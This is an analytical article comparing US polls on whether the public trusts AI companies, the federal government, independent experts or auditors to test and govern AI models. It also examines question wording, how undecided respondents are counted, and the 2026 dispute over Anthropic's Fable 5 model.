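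People seem to have considered the job of developing AI when they rated each institution, and not simply repeated their general opinion of it. In June 2018, the month of Zhang and Dafoe's survey, Gallup found that 74 percent had strong confidence in the military and 48 percent had strong confidence in higher education. When Zhang and Dafoe asked about developing AI, the ratings were nearly equal, at 49 percent for the military and 50 percent for university researchers. The two surveys used different scales, so the levels aren't strictly comparable, but the military's 26-point lead in the Gallup poll did not appear in Zhang and Dafoe's results.

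Gallup's trend also casts some doubt on Fathom's increase. Strong confidence in large technology companies was 32 percent in 2020, 24 percent in 2025 and 20 percent in 2026. The drop from 2025 to 2026 could be chance, but the drop since 2020 is too large for that. Confidence in higher education, the presidency and Congress also fell slightly between 2025 and 2026. If trust in experts, AI companies and federal agencies really rose in early 2026, it did so while confidence in these other institutions was falling.

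### Why companies sometimes rank above the government

The current ratings, in percent except for Morning Consult's net scores, are as follows:

| Survey | Job | Independent experts | Companies | Federal government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fathom, August–September 2025 | Ensure proper guardrails | 56 | 50 | 42 (agencies) |
| Anthropic, November–December 2025 | Decide how AI is developed and used | 43 | 15 | 20 |
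| Fathom, January–February 2026 | Ensure guardrails | 71 | 61 | 51 (agencies) |
| Laughlin, May 2026 | Use AI responsibly (net trust) | not offered | −14 | −28 |

The companies got higher trust ratings than the government in three of these surveys and lower ratings in the other. The term used for the companies probably doesn't explain the difference. Anthropic asked about "AI companies" and Fathom about technology companies that are developing AI, but Morning Consult's respondents rated "AI companies" slightly above "large tech companies", so the term "AI companies" does not seem to lower trust.

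The difference between the two jobs is a better explanation. Developers have to build the guardrails into a model, and a person could trust their engineers to do that well. Letting the same company decide how AI is developed and used gives it far more power. This fits Gallup's spring 2025 survey, which found much less support for companies writing the rules alone than for companies doing the testing alone.

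People may also distrust the government and AI companies for different reasons. Fathom's July 2024 survey found that 57 percent did not trust the government to create guardrails properly. Asked about possible problems, 83 percent were concerned that it lacked the expertise and 79 percent that policymakers were too slow. Complaints about the companies more often concern their motives. Among Laughlin's respondents, 31 percent agreed that AI companies put profit before the public good and 33 percent that they dismiss or play down legitimate concerns about risk.

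Companies should therefore rate higher when a question makes people think about technical skill, and the government should rate higher when it makes them think about whose interests come first. Testing requires both skill and honesty, so it is hard to predict from these ratings which of the two people would trust more to do it. Zhang and Dafoe, whose own questions were about serving the public interest, suggested that later surveys measure trust in competence, transparency and honesty separately. None of the four surveys in the table does this, so we can only guess why experts lead. They may be the only group that people consider both capable and disinterested.

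People may also want the government involved even if they have little trust in it. In Anthropic's survey, 71 percent said the government should have a part in developing and regulating AI, but only 20 percent trusted the federal government to make the decisions. Fathom found the same combination in 2024, when 66 percent wanted the government to help create guardrails. Among reviews of earlier polls, Brookings' *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance* concluded that people support regulation but trust neither governments nor tech companies to carry it out effectively on their own, and GovAI's *What does the public think about AI* found broad support for regulation but low to middling trust in both.

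Respondents rate each institution separately, so someone can rate the companies higher than the government and still want the government to overrule them. When a pollster makes respondents choose between the two, the order often reverses, as in Verasight's question about the final say in a safety dispute.

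## Compare them with questions that force a choice between government and companies

Companies outranked the federal government in most of the ratings above, but the government won by at least two to one on every question below that made people choose between the two. Most of these questions are about who should make or enforce the rules. Only one, from the polling company Verasight, is about whom people trust to judge whether a model is safe, and more than half of its respondents had no opinion.

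### The AI Policy Institute's polls

The AI Policy Institute has polled voters on self-regulation since 2023, and it also campaigns on the issue. In its launch announcement, *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches*, the institute said it would show that the public's concerns about AI are valid and use polling to press politicians for action. It wrote that the field lacked an organisation "to both gauge and shape public opinion". A pollster with these aims would rather find distrust of the companies than trust in them, so its exact questions matter.

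The first poll is the source of the figure on the AI Policy Institute's home page that 82 percent of voters don't trust tech executives to regulate AI. YouGov questioned 1,001 voters online between 18 and 21 July 2023, with a stated margin of error of 3.3 points. Asked about the statement "Tech company executives can't be trusted to self-regulate the AI industry", 82 percent agreed and 13 percent disagreed, according to AI Impacts' *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022, with updates to January 2024). The question did not ask respondents to choose between regulators.

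Some people tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster gives them, which probably raised the 82 percent share. A bigger problem for comparing institutions is that someone who trusts neither executives nor officials would also agree with the statement. Axios' *Exclusive poll* nevertheless presented the figure as evidence that voters prefer federal regulation to self-regulation.

The same poll also gave voters a direct choice. After reading brief arguments, 57 percent preferred government regulation and 18 percent preferred industry self-regulation. At least 25 percent of voters (82 − 57) distrusted the executives but did not choose the government. In a separate question, 56 percent supported having a federal agency regulate AI, 14 percent opposed it and 30 percent were unsure, according to The Hill's *Majority of Americans are concerned about rapidly developing AI*. That question did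 not mention companies as an alternative.

In the AI Policy Institute's *AIPI Survey*, which put the statement about executives to 1,053 people on other web panels, 73 percent agreed and 14 percent disagreed. Agreement was 9 points lower than in YouGov's result, a larger difference than chance would normally produce. It could reflect the panels or a change in opinion, but it is hard to say which because the survey is dated 3 May without a year. The institute weighted the sample to the 2020 election results, so the year was probably 2023 or 2024.

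The AI Policy Institute's *New Poll* describes a survey of 1,481 voters conducted between 1 and 5 June. The year was evidently 2024, since respondents also ranked priorities from the AI policy roadmap that a group of senators published that May. Of four approaches to governing AI, the institute reported that 80 percent preferred mandatory safety measures, with a government board certifying new models before release, and 24 percent preferred to let companies regulate themselves and face prosecution if people used their models illegally. These shares add up to more than 100 percent, so the question can't have been a simple forced choice.

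Those two shares add up to 104 percent, so respondents can't each have picked one approach out of four. They may have compared the approaches two at a time, as the institute's respondents did in 2026, in which case the 80 and the 24 could come from different comparisons. The poll is good evidence that certification was popular and self-regulation was not, but it doesn't show how wide the gap would be if people chose directly between them.

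The clearest pairs come from a survey of 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June 2026. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) gives the full wording of each. Before one of them, respondents read that some officials and industry leaders think AI companies "understand the technology best" and should lead on safety standards, while others want a stronger role for government because the risks could affect the public and national security. They then chose between two approaches:

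- Company-led standards, under which AI companies would write safety standards for themselves and judge their own compliance. This got 24 percent.
- Government-led standards, under which federal officials would set "clear safety standards" for the most advanced models and check that companies met them. This got 62 percent.

The other 14 percent were not sure. Each option gives one institution two jobs, writing the standards and checking that companies meet them. Someone who wants the government to write the standards and the companies to run the tests has no option to choose. The wording also slightly favours the government, because it describes the government's standards as "clear" and the companies' only as their own.

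Another pair was about whether review should be compulsory. Under voluntary review, companies "could choose to let the federal government test their most advanced models before release". Under required review, they would have to submit those models for "government safety review" first. Respondents preferred required review by 65 percent to 22. Because the government does the testing under both options, the result measures support for compulsion but doesn't show whether people prefer a government tester to the company. It is relevant to current policy because the order President Trump had signed eight days earlier made participation voluntary.

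A third pair comes closest to self-testing. Under "light-touch oversight", the government "would rely mostly on companies to test their own AI models" and step in mainly after problems occurred. 20 percent preferred this, while 68 percent preferred a formal government review process before wide release. But the options differ in timing as well as in who checks the models, so a voter might accept company tests and still object to the government waiting for something to go wrong.

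According to the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the institute wrote the questionnaire and ran the survey itself, using respondents from opt-in panels supplied by Cint Exchange. The stated margin of error is 4.2 points, compared with about 3.1 for a simple random sample of the same size, because weighting makes some people's answers count more than others'. The survey is therefore about as precise as a random sample of 540 people, since 0.98/√540 is about 0.042. A 38-point lead is too large to be explained by sampling error at that size, but the margin does not cover any bias in who joins the panels. The institute reports that YouGov repeated some of its questions in 2023 and got similar results, which is reassuring, but that was three years ago and several questions are new since then.

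The order of the questions may matter more. Shortly before these pairs, respondents had read a question that listed cyberattacks, bioweapons and nuclear attacks as reasons for government testing. It also included critics' arguments that testing could slow American AI development and give the government too much influence. Still, people who have just been thinking about nuclear attacks may be more inclined than usual to favor the government.

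The headline figures (82, 80 and 62 percent) come from three kinds of question, so they don't show that opposition to self-regulation has fallen since 2023. On the two most similar questions, the split between the government and the companies was 57 to 18 percent in 2023 and 62 to 24 percent in 2026. Both gained as fewer people were undecided. Among people who chose a side, the government's share went from 76 to 72 percent, a difference that chance could explain.

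### Verasight's question about a disputed model

For its *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), Verasight asked 1,690 adults on 18 and 19 June whom they would "trust more to determine whether the model is safe" if they had to pick. Thirty percent chose the US government, 14 percent chose "the AI company, Anthropic", and the remaining 56 percent said they weren't familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion.

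Verasight paid for the survey itself. It recruited some panel members at random by postal address or text message and others through targeted online recruitment, so the panel falls between a random sample and an opt-in panel. The stated margin of error is 2.8 points. The margin on the government's 16-point lead over Anthropic is about 3.6 points, so chance does not plausibly explain the lead.

"The model" in the question is not models in general. Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) ties the question to the dispute over Anthropic's newest models, though the published questionnaire has no introduction to show what respondents read about it. (This article also gives the last day of interviewing as 29 June, the day it came out, which is probably a slip.)

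The dispute was less than a week old when interviewing began. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. Three days later Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, sent the order restricting Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In his letter he cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that the way around Fable 5's safeguards had revealed only a few minor software flaws, all previously known, and that other public models could find them too.

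Anthropic wrote that the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, private organisations and its own staff had together spent thousands of hours trying to defeat Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had then approved the release. A respondent who trusted "the U.S. government" could therefore have been thinking of the officials who tested the model or the ones who restricted it, and the two groups seem to have reached different conclusions.

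Politics also made the question harder to answer on its merits. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put the company on a national security blacklist. On 13 June, David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, publicly accused Anthropic of being reckless, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The next day, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts took the company's side in an open letter. The government never published the order or its reasons, and Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) called its breadth unprecedented. With so little public evidence, some respondents probably answered based on their opinion of the Trump administration.

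Respondents also answered before the dispute was settled. The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions at the end of June, as Newsday (2026) reported, and Fable 5 went back on general sale, while Mythos 5 returned only for US organisations that the government had approved. By then, Anthropic had said that the government's concern began with a report from security researchers at Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud provider. The finding that set off the dispute therefore came from a third party, an answer the question did not offer.

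It isn't surprising that most people had no opinion. In the same survey, only 51 percent had heard of Claude, compared with 90 percent for ChatGPT. But the size of this group means that the result can look very different depending on the base, the set of people over whom the percentages are calculated:

| Base | US government | Anthropic | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 30 | 14 | 56 |
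| Adults with an opinion | 68 | 32 | left out |

The second row divides each share by the 44 percent who chose a side, which gives 68 percent (30/44) for the government and 32 percent (14/44) for companies. Both rows are correct, and the government leads by about two to one in each. But it would be false to say that 68 percent of Americans trust the government to judge whether the model is safe, because only 30 percent said so.

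Some pollsters publish only the equivalent of the second row. Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator (2023) reported that 76 percent of adults agreed with regulating big tech companies as public utilities and 24 percent disagreed. When two shares add up to exactly 100, respondents may not have been able to answer "not sure". The AI Policy Institute's 2023 result of 56 to 14 for a federal agency would become 80 to 20 if undecided respondents were left out.

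The 56 percent might not divide in the same way as everyone else if they had to choose. For Anthropic to draw level, about 36 of those 56 points would have to go to the company and only 20 to the government. Verasight's next question suggests the opposite. It was about safety disputes in general, and 49 percent said the government should usually have the final say "even if AI companies disagree". Fifteen percent preferred to leave it to the companies, "since they understand the technology better than regulators", and 35 percent were not sure. (Verasight gives the companies 16 percent on another page, presumably because the unrounded figure is close to 15.5.)

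The same people answered both questions. The undecided share fell by 21 points from the first to the second, the government's share rose by 19 and the companies' share barely moved. Some respondents may have switched sides, but on balance those who were undecided about the Anthropic case but had an opinion on disputes in general favoured the government.

However, a person could want the government to have the final say while trusting Anthropic's engineers more to assess the model's safety. Anthropic took a similar position in its statement protesting the order, saying that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law.

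Verasight also asked about the motives behind regulations that AI companies have proposed for their own industry. Forty-three percent of respondents said the proposals were mainly designed to benefit the companies, 9 percent said they were mainly designed to protect the public, 15 percent thought the motives were equal and 33 percent were unsure. If respondents saw the questions in the published order, this one came immediately before the one about Anthropic. One of its answers described companies shaping the rules to "block competition", so the question may have made some respondents suspicious. It was also about lobbying, and someone who thinks a company lobbies for its own benefit does not necessarily think it would fake a safety test.

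### Why companies can win the ratings and lose the choice

One more pair is useful here. In May 2023 the Tech Oversight Project (2023), which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, asked who should be the driving force behind AI policies and regulations. Congress got 41 percent and technology companies got 20. The table puts this beside the other pairs, in percent:

| Poll | Job | Government | Companies | Neither | Government's share of those who chose |
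|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tech Oversight Project, May 2023 | Drive AI policy and regulation | 41 (Congress) | 20 | 39 | 67 |
| AI Policy Institute, July 2023 | Regulate AI | 57 | 18 | 25 | 76 |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Set safety standards and check them | 62 | 24 | 14 | 72 |
| Verasight, June 2026 | Determine whether one model is safe | 30 | 14 (Anthropic) | 56 | 68 |
| Verasight, June 2026 | Have the final say in disputes | 49 | 15 | 35 | 77 |

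The ratings and the pairs are less contradictory than they look. In Fathom's survey of early 2026, 61 percent trusted technology companies to ensure guardrails and 51 percent trusted federal agencies. Suppose that the people who answered the AI Policy Institute's question on standards had the same opinions, and that everyone who trusted only the companies chose company-led standards. That option got 24 percent, so at most 24 of the 61 points can be people who trusted only the companies. The other 37 points must be people who trusted the agencies too:

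61 − 24 = 37

This is possible, because 51 percent trusted the agencies. The government would then win because most people who trusted both institutions or neither chose it. But about three-quarters of those who trusted the agencies (37 of 51) would also have to trust the companies. If the overlap is smaller than that, some people who trusted only the companies must have chosen the government.

They might do so because they trust a company's work without wanting it to be its own judge. Three of the pairs test a version of this idea by mentioning the companies' superior knowledge. The AI Policy Institute did so in its introduction to the question on standards, Verasight in the answer that gave companies the final say, and the Tech Oversight Project in an answer that credited them with "deep expertise in AI". The companies lost all three. In the last they lost to Congress, although elected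 officials are the group that people trust least in Fathom's ratings. (That pair was not neutral, because the answer for Congress also mentioned the companies' profit motives.)

A poll that asked the same people both kinds of question gives better evidence. In July 2023, seven AI companies made voluntary safety commitments to the White House, including testing before release. In Ipsos' *Most Americans want tech companies to commit to AI safeguards* (2023), 48 percent of 1,000 adults trusted the companies to keep their commitment to developing AI responsibly, and 71 percent wanted Congress to turn the promises into law. At least 19 percent (48 + 71 − 100) said both.

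The overlap is much larger among people who use AI. Of these users, 67 percent trusted the companies and 80 percent wanted a law, so at least 47 percent said both, which is 70 percent or more of those who trusted the companies. Asking people to agree or disagree with statements may have raised both shares, and wanting a law is not quite the same as wanting officials to run the tests. Even so, a large part of the public sees no conflict between trusting AI companies and regulating them by law. The trust question was also about keeping promises, which has more to do with honesty than with skill. The explanation should therefore probably go beyond technical skill and include the wish many people have for an outside check even on companies they believe act in good faith.

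People can also want the government involved without having a high opinion of it, as the Anthropic and Fathom surveys found. In an April 2023 Fox News telephone poll of registered voters, listed by AI Impacts, 76 percent said it was very or somewhat important for the federal government to regulate AI, but 59 percent had little or no confidence in its ability to do so properly. So at least 35 percent held both opinions. These voters would give the government a poor rating but might well choose it over the companies if they had to pick one.

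Some rating questions also ask about a different job for each institution. In YouGov's *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, 28 percent had at least a fair amount of confidence that technology companies developing AI would do so responsibly, and 26 percent had that much confidence in the government's ability to regulate it effectively. These similar percentages don't show whom people would choose to regulate AI. The difference in jobs can't explain Fathom's result, because Fathom asked about the same job for every institution.

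The difference between "tech companies" and "AI companies" explains much less. Ipsos got very different results when it used different names, but its two questions differed in much more than the name. In June 2023, 15 percent of its respondents trusted "the groups and companies developing AI systems" to do so responsibly. Five weeks later, 48 percent trusted the tech companies to keep their commitments, but that question followed a list of promises.

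When the same sample has judged AI companies and big technology companies on the same question, the answers have been close. Verasight asked how various institutions had affected people's personal finances. For AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, 12 percent said better and 25 percent said worse, a net score of −13. For big technology companies such as Amazon, Google and Meta, the figures were 17 and 31 percent, a net score of −14. Finances are a poor stand-in for trust, but Morning Consult also found only a small gap when it asked about using AI responsibly. Companies lost the forced choices under both names, so although the label may change how much trust people express, it doesn't account for the reversal.

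The pairs also leave out independent experts, who come first in the ratings. This omission cannot cause the reversal by itself, since a person who prefers the companies to the government should do so whether or not experts are an option. But it does affect what the government's large shares mean, because some of the 62 percent who chose government-led standards may have wanted experts in charge and picked the government as their second choice.

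None of these pollsters asked the question both with and without experts as an option, so the size of that group is unknown. The only hint comes from JUST Capital's survey of daily AI users, which offered more than two options. A federal agency led a coalition of companies by only 5 points in that survey, but daily users also trust AI companies more than most people do. A split-ballot experiment would measure the group by asking half the sample to choose between the government and the companies, and offering the other half independent experts as a third option. The drop in each side's support would show how many of its supporters preferred experts.

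## Find out who the "independent experts" are

Independent experts come first in most polls, but pollsters rarely tell respondents who these experts are. The phrase could mean university scientists, nonprofits, commercial auditors, international bodies or even government laboratories. People trust some of these groups much more than others, so a high score for "independent experts" may not mean that people have as much trust in the organisations that test AI models.

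### What "independent" can mean

Audit researchers define independence in different ways. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) sorts auditors by who hires them. An internal auditor works for the organisation being audited, an external auditor is an outsider it hires, and a third-party auditor is an outsider it does not hire, such as a nonprofit, a journalist or a regulator. By this definition, a government tester such as CAISI is a third party, but a subcontractor that Anthropic pays to build tests is not.

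*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) treats independence as a matter of degree. Self-review is the lowest grade, followed by review by a second team that reports to the same managers. Review by a separate organisation that the audited company pays comes next, and most third-party audits of algorithms work this way today, according to the paper. At the highest grade, someone other than the company appoints and pays the auditor, and the auditor has an enforceable right of access.

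METR does not fit neatly into any of these grades because it accepts no money from AI companies but needs their permission to examine their unreleased models. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) describes this dependence as a general problem, since developers decide who gets access to their models and in what form. Researchers who probe a model may also lose their access or face legal threats.

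*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes several ways to make auditors more independent. Auditors would disclose their financial ties, standard contracts would stop companies from shopping around for a favourable auditor, and people would have to wait before moving between auditing and industry. The paper also recommends urgently looking for ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

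*Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (2024) describes one option, in which a public body appoints private auditors. The company could not pick its own auditor, but the auditor could still have a conflict of interest if it also sold the company other services. The extra bureaucracy might cause delays, and private auditors might get less access to evidence than a public authority would.

Poll respondents probably know little about this and have to decide what "independent" means. Some may count the government as independent. In *Norwegian Consumers' Skepticism towards Smoke-Flavoring of Salmon*, one group of consumers found research more credible when independent groups had confirmed it, and the study's example of such research is work by the Norwegian Food Safety Authority, a government agency. Americans may be less willing to call a federal agency independent. But in a focus group that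 Fathom ran in 2025, an Ohio voter suggested a higher level of government or "some administration or independent company", as if any of these would be acceptable.

### The options that pollsters offer

In Gallup's survey, 72 percent wanted independent experts to test AI, but Gallup published no definition of "independent experts." Anthropic's summary of its survey does not define the phrase either.

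Fathom used a longer label, "Independent subject matter experts, including those from groups representing the public interest." It covers campaigners as well as scientists, and a campaign group can be independent of AI companies without being neutral about them. Fathom also asked about "independent organizations" and "non-profit organizations", and the three ratings were within 5 points of each other, so respondents may not have distinguished much between the three groups. Fathom's 2026 summary groups independent experts and nonprofits as "third parties".

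A survey for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce extreme risks from technology, divided the experts into more specific groups. The firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 adults online between 29 September and 5 October 2025 and reported a margin of error of 2.2 points. According to its *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), all respondents were randomly selected, but some came from a panel, so the sample may still be biased.

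Respondents said who should decide whether and how to develop two kinds of advanced AI. "Expert-level" AI would work on its own and match skilled professionals at a wide range of tasks, while "superhuman" AI would far exceed the best humans at almost all mental tasks. The top three choices for both were international scientific organisations, national government regulatory agencies and independent scientific organisations. Technology companies came fourth.

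The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that national agencies were a "very close second". It also reports that around half of adults favoured scientific organisations, counting international and independent ones together. The international organisations ranked higher than the independent ones, so about 25 percent of adults or more must have favoured them.

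Scientists and government regulators are almost tied when each group is listed separately, but scientists are well ahead when the two scientific groups are added together. The institute combined the two groups in its summary, under the heading "The public looks to scientific organizations on AI". Both descriptions are fair, but only the first shows how much support the regulators had.

The survey also asked whose guidance on AI safety people trusted most. AI researchers at universities came first. The other leading sources were international bodies, AI researchers at nonprofits and independent technology journalists. The Future of Life Institute puts the combined figure for international bodies and the two groups of researchers at 69 percent. About one in five respondents trusted nobody. If the 69 percent counts everyone who named at least one of those three, only about one in ten respondents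 named only other sources, such as journalists or the companies.

International bodies ranked close to independent experts in the Future of Life Institute's survey but far behind them in Anthropic's. The answer options may partly explain the difference. Anthropic offered "independent experts" as a single option, which people could choose with either a professor or a nonprofit in mind. The Future of Life Institute split these experts by employer, so each group had a smaller share. The questions also differed, and taking advice from an international body is a smaller step than letting it make decisions.

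The table shows which options in each survey a reader might count as independent:

| Survey | Job | Options that might count as independent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, spring 2025 | Test AI before release | Independent experts | 72% |
| Fathom, August–September 2025 | Ensure proper guardrails | Subject matter experts; independent organisations; nonprofits | 56%; 54%; 51% |
| Future of Life Institute, September–October 2025 | Determine whether and how to develop advanced AI | International scientific organisations; independent scientific organisations | First; third |
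| Future of Life Institute, same survey | Give guidance on AI safety | University researchers; international bodies; nonprofit researchers; technology journalists | University researchers first |
| Anthropic, November–December 2025 | Decide how AI is developed and used | Independent experts; international bodies | 43%; 20% |
| Sargent and colleagues, March–April 2025 | Manage and operate advanced AI | None, unless a multinational partnership counts | "None of the above" first |

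None of these surveys named commercial auditors as an option. Respondents who wanted an accounting firm or a specialist testing company to test AI models would have had to choose "independent experts" or "independent organizations", and the results do not show how many chose those options for that reason.

### RAND's "none of the above"

Sargent and colleagues at the research organisation RAND surveyed 2,000 adults through its American Life Panel in March and April 2025 and published the results in 2026. To find out what kind of institution the public would trust to oversee advanced AI, they asked "who would you trust most to manage and operate them?" They thought people would have clearer opinions on this than on abstract forms of governance.

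Respondents had to pick one of seven answers: the US government, a foreign government, private firms, a public-private partnership, a multinational partnership, no oversight necessary or none of the above. The list did not include an auditor, a university or a nonprofit.

"None of the above" was the most common answer, and more than half of the people who chose something else picked one of the two partnerships. If *n* is the share who chose "none of the above", neither partnership got more than *n*, so together they got at most 2*n*. They also got more than half of the remaining answers, which is more than (1 − *n*)/2. So 2*n* must be greater than (1 − *n*)/2, which means that *n* is more than one fifth.

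Support for the partnerships does not show support for independent testers, because a public-private partnership includes companies, possibly the one that built the model. Sargent and colleagues use "multinational partnership" to mean cooperation between countries, like the International Atomic Energy Agency, but people often use "multinational" for a large company. If respondents saw only the label, some may have thought of a company instead.

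Sargent and colleagues interpret "none of the above" as a way of giving no opinion. This is plausible, since the list had no "don't know" option and few people have thought about who should operate an AI system more capable than humans. Their statistical analysis, which compares each option with "none of the above" while holding people's other traits constant, also provides some support. People who cared more about American leadership in AI were more likely to choose each of the other options over "none", as one would expect if those who answered "none" were less interested in the subject. Men and people with household incomes above $50,000 were also more likely to choose either partnership over "none", which fits because women and people on lower incomes often give more "don't know" answers in surveys about technology.

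But three pieces of evidence suggest that many people who chose "none of the above" literally meant that none of these institutions is the one they trust most.

An earlier question in the survey gave "the U.S. government or a non-profit organization" as examples of who might monitor the most capable systems. Seventy-eight percent of respondents rated the importance of such monitoring at 6 or higher on a scale up to 10, and 48 percent gave it a 10. The later list of seven included no nonprofit, so respondents who liked that idea could accurately have answered "none of the above."

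Second, a lack of interest does not explain all of the statistical results. If "none" mainly meant "no opinion", people who cared a lot about monitoring should have been less likely to choose it over any kind of overseer. They were less likely to choose it over multinational partnerships or the US government, but more likely to choose it over private firms. The model estimates that someone who rated monitoring at 10 had 38 percent lower odds of choosing private firms over "none" than an otherwise similar person who rated it at 5. (The coefficient is −0.097 per point, and e^(−0.097 × 5) is about 0.62.) Some people who wanted strong oversight seem to have rejected the companies and found nobody else on the list to trust.

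Third, a person who doesn't want anyone to build such systems has no reason to trust anyone to operate them. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, 64 percent said that superhuman AI should never be developed or should wait until it is proven safe and controllable. Someone with that opinion could easily answer "none of the above" and might also care little whether America leads in AI. The link between "none" and a lack of concern for American leadership therefore fits this explanation as well as it fits the one Sargent and colleagues prefer.

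The people who trusted nobody in the Future of Life Institute's survey also seem to be a mixed group. This answer was especially common among people who had never used AI (35 percent), which suggests unfamiliarity, and common among those very concerned about AI's long-term impact (30 percent), which suggests distrust. "None of the above" in RAND's survey is probably a similar mixture. Without a separate "don't know" option, we can't tell how large each part is, so the result can't be used as evidence that Americans have no opinion or that they distrust everyone.

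### Scientists and their employers

A survey could find out more directly who counts as an independent expert by asking how much people trust scientists who work for different employers. No recent American survey on AI seems to have published this. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports a University of Wisconsin–Madison survey of 2,519 adults from October 2025. It mentions that trust in scientists to keep the public's interests in mind differs by party, but gives no figures for this and no breakdown by employer.

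A 2013 survey for the Wellcome Trust, a foundation that funds health research, did ask about scientists' employers, though not about AI. According to *A review of the key issues associated with the commercialization of biobanks*, 66 percent of UK residents trusted university scientists completely or a great deal. Only 34 percent trusted government scientists that much, and 32 percent trusted industry scientists that much.

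If Americans feel the same way about AI, calling government testers "scientists" or "experts" would do little to increase trust in them. Americans might trust CAISI's staff about as much as they trust a company's own researchers, and trust a professor twice as much as either. But this pattern may not hold in other countries, because the same review reports that Australians have consistently had high trust in both government research organisations and universities.

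The gap between universities and everyone else matters because universities do little of the testing that developers have announced. None of the six outside evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI named in autumn 2026 is a university. A respondent who chose "independent experts" while thinking of a professor might trust a consultancy less, or a small nonprofit they had never heard of.

### Fathom's poll on verification organisations

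Fathom has also polled the public on the independent verification organisations (IVOs) that it campaigns for. Its *Independent Verification Organizations (IVOs)* reports that 67 percent of Americans had a positive impression of the idea and 17 percent had a negative one. The other 16 percent were neutral or unsure.

Fathom describes an IVO as an independent, expert-led organisation that checks whether AI systems meet safety and accountability criteria. The government authorises a marketplace of these organisations, and companies can volunteer to be verified to show they meet a higher standard of care. Fathom's *Designing Trustworthy Public-Private Verification Frameworks for AI Governance* adds that the government would set the outcomes AI systems must achieve, then license competing verifiers.

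Neither description covers who would pay or choose the verifier. In a voluntary market with several competing verifiers, the company would presumably do both. An IVO would then belong to the third of the four grades in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, as a separate organisation that the audited company pays. Government licensing would help if officials were willing to revoke a lenient verifier's licence, but companies would still have a reason to look for the most lenient verifier that kept its licence.

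Fathom's summary does not give the wording of the question, so it is unclear whether respondents learned any of this. Few people can have had an opinion on IVOs before the interview, so their answers were mostly reactions to whatever description they heard. If it was like the one in the summary, they were told that the organisations were independent and expert-led before they could judge this for themselves. The 67 percent is therefore better evidence that people like the idea of independent verification than that they would trust a particular verifier.

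Fathom did test one drawback of verification in early 2026. It reports that 86 percent still considered trust and verification important when the question included the words "even if it slows innovation". Companies usually complain about the loss of speed, but the public might worry more about a different drawback, the verifier's dependence on its client.

### What happens to trust when the client pays

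No published study appears to have measured how public trust in an AI auditor changes when people learn that the audited company pays for the audit. The closest AI research tests whether certificates and labels raise trust at all, and its results are mixed. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025) reviews several of these studies, including one from 2024 that found AI certification labels had no effect. Research on online shops, however, found that a seal of assurance increased customers' trust and reduced their concerns. An earlier study of labels found no effect, perhaps because participants did not know what the label meant. Most people would not recognise an AI auditor's label either.

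*Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) interviewed people about AI labels and found mixed opinions on whether companies should certify themselves or leave it to a third party. One interviewee wanted a central scheme so that not everyone could make up their own label. This suggests that the issuer matters to some people, but a small set of interviews cannot show how much. Self-certification is also a more extreme case than paying an outside auditor.

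Research on medicine addresses payment more directly. Americans are more confident that a new drug is safe when a university funded the safety research than when a drug company did, according to earlier work cited in *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims*. *Perceived conflict of interest in health science partnerships* reviews experiments in which only some participants learned that industry had funded a piece of research. Those who did thought the research was worse and trusted the researchers less, and larger financial conflicts reduced trust further. Surveys in Germany, Sweden and Australia also found that people consider research less credible if a company funded or conducted it, according to *Beware of vested interests*.

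These findings make it likely that trust in an AI auditor would fall if people knew the developer was paying, but they don't show by how much. Most of the experiments were about scientists who produce research, whereas auditors check someone else's work. Many people also know that companies pay the accountants who audit their books, and may regard this as normal.

Studies also disagree about how much money matters compared with the quality of the work. In the experiments on ad hominem attacks, people changed their attitude to a scientific claim when they heard that the scientist had a conflict of interest, but not when they heard that the scientist was sloppy or poorly educated. If people judge AI auditors the same way, a payment from the developer could damage an auditor's reputation more than doubts about their skill. However, the same paper cites a study in which the quality of a researcher's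 methods mattered much more than the source of funding.

Government testing would not remove every suspicion about financial motives. In *Women's Health Information-Seeking Experiences and Preferences for Health Communications on FDA-Regulated Products*, several focus group participants trusted the FDA but also thought it had a conflict of interest, because they believed it had financial reasons to support certain drug companies. A few trusted the agency without knowing exactly what it does. People could suspect a similar conflict of interest in a government AI tester that works closely with developers.

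People may also accept an arrangement they distrust. According to the review in *Perceived conflict of interest in health science partnerships*, patients do not seem much less likely to join a clinical trial when they learn of a conflict of interest. And people may want companies to bear the cost. Eom and colleagues found that 52 percent of respondents in the Wisconsin survey supported industry funding for AI research and 47 percent supported federal funding. Some of those who preferred industry money may not have wanted taxpayers to pay, and they might feel the same way about audits.

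IVOs would lose their majority in Fathom's result only if about a quarter of the people with a positive impression (17 of the 67 points) changed their minds on learning that the company pays. The experiments on medical research suggest that a loss that large could be possible, but they are a poor basis for predicting it because they measured trust in researchers, not support for a policy.

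## Test whether people tell government testers from private auditors

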